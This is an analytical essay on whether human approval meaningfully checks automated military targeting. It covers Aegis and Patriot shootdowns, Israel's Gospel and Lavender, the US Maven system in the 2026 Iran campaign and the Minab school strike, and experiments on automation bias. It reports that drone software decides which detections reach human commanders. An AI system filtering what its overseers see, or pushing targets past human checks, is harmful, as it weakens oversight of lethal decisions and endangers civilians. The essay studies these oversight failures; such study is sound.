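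Fogarty's findings don't support the claim that the crew overruled a machine's classification. Aegis correctly recorded the climb and the Mode III code, both consistent with an airliner, and the crew misread or overlooked this data. But the investigation doesn't describe Aegis classifying the aircraft as an airliner. Operators had entered the labels in the system, first "assumed enemy" and then F-14. One automatic identification rule in the ship's settings covered only tracks above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and it could only label them "assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked.

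The senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either error was decisive, because without the F-14 label the plane would still have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it as a threat. If Crowe was right, the standing order did more damage than the sailors' mistakes. Under that order, the crew could label the flight an enemy without evidence, and they then had about four minutes to find enough evidence to remove the label. Crist said he would correct the order.

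### Similar systems, different organisations

Kahn and colleagues argue in the 2024 study that an organisation's procedures can build in automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said the Army's air-defence training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement, and success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to crews' trust. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier researcher's conclusion that poorly trained staff make a semi-automatic system fully automatic in practice.

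The US Navy left more of the identification to people. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual included a warning that IFF equipment may not be working properly.

This comparison shows that two services can use very similar automation in quite different ways. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer, or that its crews learned to distrust the machine. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it may not describe how that crew trained. Sailors following it were also to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come, which is close to the reasoning that led to the Tornado's loss.

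Adding people doesn't guarantee more checks, either. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report of a descent, but Crowe could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators read a civilian code and took the plane for a pilgrimage flight, and the captain judged it no threat to the ship. Their view of the aircraft didn't reach Rogers in time to affect the decision. Accidents like these show how oversight can fail, but measuring how often people over-trust a machine requires experiments.

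### The argument from speed

The main argument for automatic fire is that people are too slow to stop a missile. Suppose a crew must fire within T seconds for an interceptor to work, and needs t seconds to learn something the software has not taken into account. The crew can have a good reason to veto a mistaken shot only if t is less than T. If t is longer, waiting may lose the chance to intercept, and approving the shot adds nothing to the machine's judgement. Crowe noted that an Iranian Silkworm anti-ship missile would reach its target within seconds of launch. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol.

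Crews often have more time to check when the target is a piloted aircraft. Flight 655 covered about six nautical miles a minute. Rogers had permission to fire when it was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to match a fighter. He fired when it was about ten miles away. Waiting gave the crew roughly another minute and a half, many times longer than it takes to read an altitude from a screen, but they did not use it to make that useful check. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less time and fewer ways to check, and waiting was risky because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

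An armed force could try to limit automatic fire to missiles and leave aircraft to human judgement. This rule works only if the software correctly distinguishes the two. In both of the 2003 shootdowns, the software had labelled an aircraft as a missile, so the rule would not have protected the pilots.

Much of what went wrong in 2003 was determined before the final minute. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria for classifying an object as a missile, staff could have loaded the Mode 1 codes, and planners could have routed aircraft around the batteries. ARI similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of AI weapons are largely fixed once a system is in service. A learned classifier would have had no written criteria to narrow, so engineers would have had to retrain it on examples of descending aircraft.

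Automatic fire remains part of air defence. ARI lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, as capable of it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised systems from an extra senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, applies lessons from the Tornado case to the NASAMS air-defence missiles that an Australian regiment is due to receive.

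The Defense Science Board expected future Patriot batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. The crew would endanger friendly pilots if they left all firing to the automatic system, but might let missiles through if they stopped to check every track.

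## Gaza and Iran: human approval of machine-generated targets

An air-defence crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, but a house in Gaza or a naval base in Iran will usually still be there the next day, so staff could in principle check it properly before a strike. How long they spend checking each target depends mostly on how many targets their commanders want and how soon.

The Israeli and US militaries both maintain that people, not software, decide what to strike. But the amount of work involved in approving a target can vary widely. An officer who reads the intelligence on a suspect and reaches their own conclusion would count as a human in the loop, and so would one who only confirms that the file is about the right person.

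The evidence about which of these happened is uneven. Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli systems comes from unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of it. American officials have described their software more openly, but by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into a missile strike that hit an Iranian school.

### Gospel and the supply of targets

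The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the 2014 war. In 2019 the military set up a division with hundreds of staff to find more. The division uses a machine-learning system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that resemble ones that analysts have already linked to the enemy. Gospel then recommends a target, such as a rocket launcher, a command post or a suspected fighter's home, and an analyst decides whether to pass it on to the forces that carry out strikes.

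The Israeli military has described this arrangement publicly, so it is not in dispute that a human approves the targets. The military has not disclosed exactly which data Gospel uses, how long the analyst takes, or how much of the underlying intelligence the analyst reads.

Gospel is best known for its effect on the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the target division produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021, half of which Israeli forces attacked. Over the 11 days of that war, that would be about 550 attacked targets. Other reporting attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to Gospel. Kohavi may have been counting the work of the whole division, including people, so the often-quoted 100 a day is a poor measure of what the software produced. Figures from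 the next war have the same problem. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in December 2023 that the military was striking as many as 250 targets a day, but could not establish how many had come from Gospel.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found a gap in the system's data after the 2021 war. Analysts had kept intelligence on what they judged to be targets but discarded intelligence on what they had examined and rejected. A classifier needs both kinds of example to learn to tell targets from non-targets. If it trains on few rejected cases, it can give a harmless building a high score because training rarely penalised that mistake. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

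The Guardian reported that each target's file also contained an estimate of how many civilians a strike would probably kill. A senior Israeli military source told the newspaper that an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building and shows the result as green, yellow or red. These colours are close to a yes-or-no output, although they bear on whether a strike is proportionate, not on who the target is. The source called the measurement "very accurate", but two buildings with quite different numbers of people inside could both be green. An officer who sees only the colour can't tell how many people are estimated to be inside, or who set the limit for green.

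### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender marks people as possible targets. Much of the public account of the system comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously in 2024 to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The two outlets shared the testimony with The Guardian.

According to these officers, Lavender processes surveillance data to find people who are likely to be junior members of Hamas, which governed Gaza, or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It gives each person a score, and the number of people it marked depended on the cut-off, which could be changed according to how sure commanders wanted to be. At one point the list contained as many as 37,000 Palestinian men.

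The officers said the military approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a sample of the list and found it 90% accurate. Because the sample came from the list, this figure measures the share of Lavender's yeses that were right, not its overall accuracy. If the same share held for all 37,000 men, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake.

The 10% error rate applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose commanders then lowered the cut-off to get more targets, adding 10,000 people, half of them wrongly. The list would contain 8,700 mistakes among 47,000 names, or nearly 19%, but staff might still quote 10%. The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so someone linked to Hamas is not necessarily a fighter.

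After Lavender marked a person, an officer had to approve them as a target. One of the six described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and adding nothing but a formal sign-off. +972 reported that the main check was whether the person was male. This could catch some mistakes, such as when a suspect's phone now belonged to a woman, but not when the person marked was a civilian man.

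The Guardian's sources said that in earlier wars, staff discussed whether an individual was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, commanders pressed for more targets and the process became much faster. One officer defended this by saying that a junior fighter does not justify much staff time in a war, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". That tolerance for error is harder to defend if, as two of the officers said, forces typically attacked low-ranking suspects with unguided bombs, which destroyed whole homes and killed everyone inside.

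The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's additional restrictions.

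A directive shows what analysts were supposed to do, but analysts under pressure to produce more targets may have done less. Similarly, one officer's 20 seconds may not have been typical.

Later reporting also casts doubt on the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In a footnote to their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of this "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The footnote is brief and cautiously worded, and they treat the wider controversy as outside the scope of their paper, so it gives reason to doubt the 20-second claim but does not refute it.

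The two accounts are also partly compatible. An officer could spend 20 seconds on a name because commanders had already decided that a score above the cut-off was good enough. In that case, choosing the cut-off was the most important human decision, and approving each name added little. Records of what officers saw on their screens, and for how long, could settle the question, but the Israeli military has not released any.

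### What Maven shows its users

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, shows its users much more information. It combines image recognition with intelligence reports, surveillance data and information about the military's own forces. By 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Yellow boxes on the display mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Users can approve or reject a target, rank it against others, see which suitable weapons are nearest, and send the decision directly to a weapon system.

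In a public demonstration in 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares the process to ordering from a food-delivery app that recommends what the customer will probably like. The comparison fits the few clicks an approval takes, but leaves out the people who may have spent days on a target before it reached the screen.

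A yellow box alone gives the user little more than a "yes". Specialists put Maven's object-recognition accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Military Times article that Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) published in Spanish. Without a test date or a description of the images, these figures are a weak guide to how the software performed in 2026, but they suggest why a user would need to look at the picture inside the box.

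Maven's supporters cite how few people it needs. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with a team of 20. According to Kahn and colleagues, the corps performed about as well as the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also credit Maven with making accurate targeting 100 times faster.

This comparison shows that the newer system is much faster and needs far fewer people, but it doesn't include a rate of mistaken targets for either group. The scrutiny each target gets also depends on which jobs disappeared. It could be the same as before if the 2,000 people mostly copied coordinates and passed files between offices. But if some of them re-examined each picture, the smaller team has fewer chances to notice a wrong label.

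### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that the software suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance as planners prepared the campaign (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). By 11 March, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day.

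Accounts differ on how many of these targets came from AI. Maven incorporated Claude, a large language model (software that reads and writes text) from the American company Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the government over military uses of its models. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and says the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites it has already identified.

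Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an officer could call the same highlighted building a "suggested target" or a "point of interest". Many targets also predate the software, because American planners had been compiling lists for a possible war with Iran for decades. Two people familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that many locations came from Israeli intelligence.

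Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that normally staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a three-star officer approves it, although a sensitive target can go higher. According to Albergotti, reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images taken at different times.

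On paper, this is a much fuller review than the one the Israeli officers described. But three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

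### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175. Iranian state media later gave figures of 168 children and 14 adults.

The building had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a painted sports field appeared and the walls became blue and pink. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to the Washington Post. The school also had its own website. Anyone who checked the site again had plenty of evidence that children used it.

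The US military either did not take that look or did not act on it. In March, people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains a database of possible targets and had coded the school as a military target. Central Command's officers were responsible for checking the data they received. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old agency data against newer imagery. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who separately confirmed that the preliminary findings held the United States responsible.

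It is less clear what the planners thought they were hitting. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the area but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

Reporters and senators have since described several earlier chances to correct the record. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged changes at the school in 2019, but the note was missed, and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the department had not heeded the analyst's concerns and had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If so, the school had passed human review more than once, and each review may have relied on the one before.

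There were also warnings much closer to the strike. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. One source added that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

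These accounts are consistent with each other, but they rest largely on unnamed sources. The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. The officer leading the independent inquiry had submitted findings to Central Command in April.

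According to Cohen, the military had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source attributed this to "damage control". A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its report until after the November midterm elections.

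### Whether AI played a part at Minab

Investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from human error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who had built the target lists. A former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved and expected that the site had already been on a target list.

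In September, three Democratic senators asked for investigations, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geospatial data at Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this. The senators' wording could mean that a model recommended the school as a target, or that software displayed a label people had written years earlier. The findings made public so far do not show that a machine-learning system identified the school as a target or recommended striking it. Anonymous statements from the second week of the war do not rule out a role for AI either, especially while the full report remains unpublished.

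Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it could have compared the satellite images or found the school online. AI would plausibly have detected the changes. But an analyst and a surveillance tool reportedly had already detected them, and neither finding reached the people who approved the strike. Better detection would have helped only if someone had connected it to the target database and commanders had waited for the result.

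The American military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven. Using old maps, the CIA misidentified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners ordered the strike, assuming the CIA had verified the site. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three Chinese citizens died. For the planners in 1999, as for the officers in 2026, a label from another agency worked much like a yes-or-no output, giving them a conclusion that they acted on without examining the evidence behind it.

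### How near each system comes to a bare yes or no

The table shows what is known about approvals in each system. "Reported" means the information comes from unnamed sources or press accounts.

| | Gospel | Lavender | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Surveillance data; exact sources undisclosed | Surveillance data on individuals (reported) | Imagery, intelligence reports and data on US forces |
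| Output shown | A recommended target (acknowledged); an estimate of civilian deaths in the file (reported) | A score for each person (reported); the Israeli military denies using AI to identify or predict operatives | Marked locations on a map; coordinates, priorities and suggested weapons (reported) |
| Approver | An intelligence analyst, before the target goes to the forces | An intelligence officer (reported) | Usually a three-star officer, after legal review (reported) |
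| Time per target | Undisclosed | About 20 seconds (one officer); disputed | Undisclosed; the software prepares targets in minutes instead of hours or days (reported) |
| Checks | The analyst's own review; depth undisclosed | Mainly whether the person is male (reported); a full independent examination (Israeli military) | Vetting by analysts and lawyers, with another look 24 to 48 hours before (reported); possibly skipped for older targets |

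By the six officers' account, Lavender comes closest to a system that gives only a yes or no. It outputs a score, but once commanders have set a cut-off, an officer with 20 seconds to decide has little use for the difference between a high score and a very high one. The officer is left with a name and an instruction to approve it unless something is obviously wrong. The Israeli military says analysts use Lavender to look up intelligence and then reach their own conclusions, which would make it far from a yes-or-no system.

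It is harder to tell whether Gospel is opaque. Each building it recommends as a target comes with a file that an analyst can read, but nobody outside the military can tell whether the file explains why the software chose that building.

Of these systems, Maven shows the most on screen beyond a bare verdict. Its users can see what surrounds a target, and the software can combine several kinds of evidence, but users need time to examine it. An analyst with an hour could compare old and new images of a building inside a yellow box, while a commander with hundreds of targets to approve might read only the label. According to Cohen's sources, commanders approved the strikes at Minab even though the databases contained explicit warnings that the intelligence was old.

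Some machine decisions take effect before anyone can approve them. Internal Israeli documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe Server in the Sky, software that runs on computers aboard Hermes surveillance and strike drones. It detects and classifies targets and determines whether to relay the information to command centres, the air force or ground troops. The officer who approves a strike can question a target that the drone reports, but may never learn about something the software does not relay, such as a family walking into the building next door.

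## Experiments on when people follow or reject a machine's advice

No outsider can count how often officers in Gaza or Iran approved a wrong recommendation, so researchers have simulated the decision in experiments where they control the advice people see. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer so readily to AI targeting recommendations that their approval is little more than a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky, an Israeli law lecturer who helped to run one of the experiments, objects that they often offer no evidence for this and tend to overlook research in which people distrusted machines when the stakes were high.

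Automation bias is relying too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is relying on it too little. To measure either, a researcher has to know how reliable the machine's advice is and what the person would have decided without it. The experiments on military users vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

### Following wrong advice

In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians had taken part in an identical experiment that two of the researchers ran in nine countries in 2022.

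Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds per picture and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, received advice from what the screen described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood.

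The advice was close to a yes-or-no output. It consisted of a label, friendly or enemy, and a statement that the source had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. It included no score and no mention of the wings or the tail. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so about half of it was wrong. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

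| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct and nobody could make this mistake. The estimates in the last row come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues ran it on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The higher figures are the better guide to how often wrong advice leads to this mistake. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1%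 for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so they do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Yet neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Only 236 of the 529 cadets the course director invited completed the survey, three years after the civilians did, so the groups may differ in ways the model did not capture.

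An Australian experiment came closer to an actual decision to fire. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the patrol and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no difference to the first 54 trainees, who saw clear video, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, expecting them to need the labels more.

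With clear video, trainees made the right decision 78.6% of the time when the labels were correct, 78.2% when there were none and 75.9% when they were wrong. With blurred video, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%) or none (66.7%). None of these differences was statistically significant. But each percentage is based on only about 216 decisions for clear video and 108 for blurred video, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points for clear video and 12 for blurred. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect even if wrong labels misled the trainees about as often as wrong advice misled the cadets.

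The trainees decided independently but were often wrong. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. With clear video, military clothing and wrong labels, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision for the rifle and 32% for the camera, so trainees would usually have shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve accuracy. Trainees were highly confident even when they were wrong.

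Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that with clear video, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. This is hard to reconcile with the camera result. The two would be consistent if the percentages were shares of the trainees' decisions, so that 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their shots were right. In that case, nearly a third of the shots hit someone who was not holding a weapon.

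### Rejecting or ignoring sound advice

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They count aversion whenever a participant didn't switch answers after correct advice, which gives the 44.4% and 45.1% in the table. The totals imply that this count includes cases where the participant already agreed with the AI. For example, a cadet who first answers "enemy" and then hears from the AI that the aircraft is an enemy has no reason to switch.

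Cadets and civilians had nearly identical "aversion" rates but may have treated correct advice quite differently. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that people's first answers were right as often as in practice, though they were probably worse in the experiment because the practice rounds had no time limit. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice. On that assumption, cadets already had the correct answer in about 199 of those rounds, which leaves 59 in which the advice could have helped. They switched in 29 rounds, so they turned down useful advice in about 30, or half of the 59. The same calculation suggests that civilians turned it down about 80% of the time.

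Even when participants turned down correct advice, they may not have distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer. The advice was also right only half the time, so on a question with two possible answers it contained no information. Participants did not know this, but someone who ignored every recommendation would have done no worse on average. By the usual definition, that person would not have rejected the advice more than its reliability warranted.

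The largest of these studies compared trust in machines with trust in people. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky published it as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some using intelligence from the AI system and others using intelligence from human intelligence officers.

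Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features explaining the AI's output led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. A reader who summarised the study below that post writes that the second experiment showed participants three items of source data for each strike. The same reader notes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

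Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows which source people preferred, but not whether they relied on either one to the right degree. Suppose 70% of the strikes proposed by each source are sound, and officers approve 95% of the human analysts' proposals and 85% of the machine's. These officers favour human advice, but they still approve too many of the machine's recommendations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the real gap, so it is unclear how much protection this wariness would give in practice.

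For the same reason, closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. If fuller information led participants to approve more of the AI's strikes, their decisions improved only if those additional strikes were sound.

### What people base their trust on

The West Point cadets seem to have cared more about how much a source had been tested than about whether it was human. They switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. They switched about equally often on advice from an AI (6.5%) and from a human analyst (6.1%). The civilians hardly responded to either distinction.

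Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence, as West Point tries to teach them to do. In the experiment, though, the supposedly well-tested source was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets could not find this out, and a soldier in the field would be in much the same position if a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested its software. A statement about testing gives the soldier more information than a verdict alone, but its usefulness depends on its accuracy.

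Seeing a mistake had a stronger effect on the Australian trainees, many of whom reported that once they noticed a wrong label, they stopped trusting later labels, including the correct ones. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest two reasons why the labels had so little influence. The researchers had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar technology. The trainees' reports partly fit the second explanation, since fewer said that the labels had no effect when the video was blurred. In those clips, 37.7% said that correct labels had affected their decision positively and 45.2% said that wrong ones had affected it negatively. These reports may not match what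 the trainees did, because the labels did not significantly change how often the trainees were right.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI that supports strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents see descriptions of a system that vary several features at once. By comparing responses across many combinations, a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko explains that the design varied nine features, covering how forces use the technology, what results it brings and who oversees it.

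Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. He adds in the Brookings Institution edition, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), that respondents were generally doubtful about working with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong enemy.

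These are opinions about imaginary systems, and nobody in the survey had to accept or reject a recommendation. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve weapons they don't trust and called this a serious problem. An officer might do so because a commander expects it or because the alternative seems worse. A survey of trust would record this officer as sceptical, but their approval would have the same effect as a trusting officer's.

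### What changes in combat

The participants' choices put no lives at risk. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing the survey, whether or not they identified aircraft correctly. Real consequences might make people more careful, as the Israeli participants' greater reluctance when collateral damage was high suggests. But not firing can also be dangerous. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed that a missile was coming straight at them, so doubting the machine seemed dangerous.

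The experiments were also short. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire. Some Australian trainees found the clips slow and felt no urgency. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Someone that tired might accept a label that a rested cadet would question, or might miss a detail that contradicts it. None of the experiments tested the effect of fatigue, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list among the limitations of their own experiment.

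In daily use, people also develop habits that they would not develop in ten or twelve trials. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that is right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, so an operator could work through a shift without seeing it fail. The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong half the time, and the Australian trainees could often see for themselves that a label was wrong. Neither experiment gave participants a long run of good advice followed by a rare mistake, which is when over-reliance would be most likely.

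Participants could also check the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their error count because participants could not verify the advice in them. Those rounds are closer to the situation of a soldier who gets an unexplained verdict. Someone looking at a picture can see that a label reading "rifle" points to a camera, but an officer who sees only a name and a high score can't tell from them whether the person is a fighter. The cadets' 8.3% figure therefore measures how people treat advice they can check, and it could be a poor guide to cases where they can't.

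The order of events at West Point probably helped as well. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the screen reminded them of that answer when they made their final choice. In most systems in use, the person sees the machine's label first. An analyst who opens Maven and finds a yellow box around a building hasn't yet formed an opinion about it, so researchers can't measure the analyst's reliance on the machine by counting changes of mind. A better test would give some participants the advice at the start and others only after they had answered, and compare how many mistakes each group made.

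Workload is another difference. Cadets resisted most wrong advice even though they had less time for each picture than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each Lavender target. But their task required them to compare three visible features, and nobody was waiting for them to approve a set number of targets. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, quotes the head of US Central Command as saying that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that human judgement becomes procedural instead of reflective at such speeds. To test that, researchers would have to vary how many decisions people face and what their superiors demand, as well as how long each picture stays on the screen.

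All the mistaken switches at West Point were errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could not study errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The Australian clips without labels don't fill this gap, because trainees could see that all the labelling was missing. A closer test would be a screen on which the software has labelled the vehicles and the adults but not the child standing behind them. An operator who has come to rely on labels may not search the rest of the picture. This kind of error could be common in targeting, where the fact that should stop a strike is often something the software does not check for.

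### Whether approval is a rubber stamp

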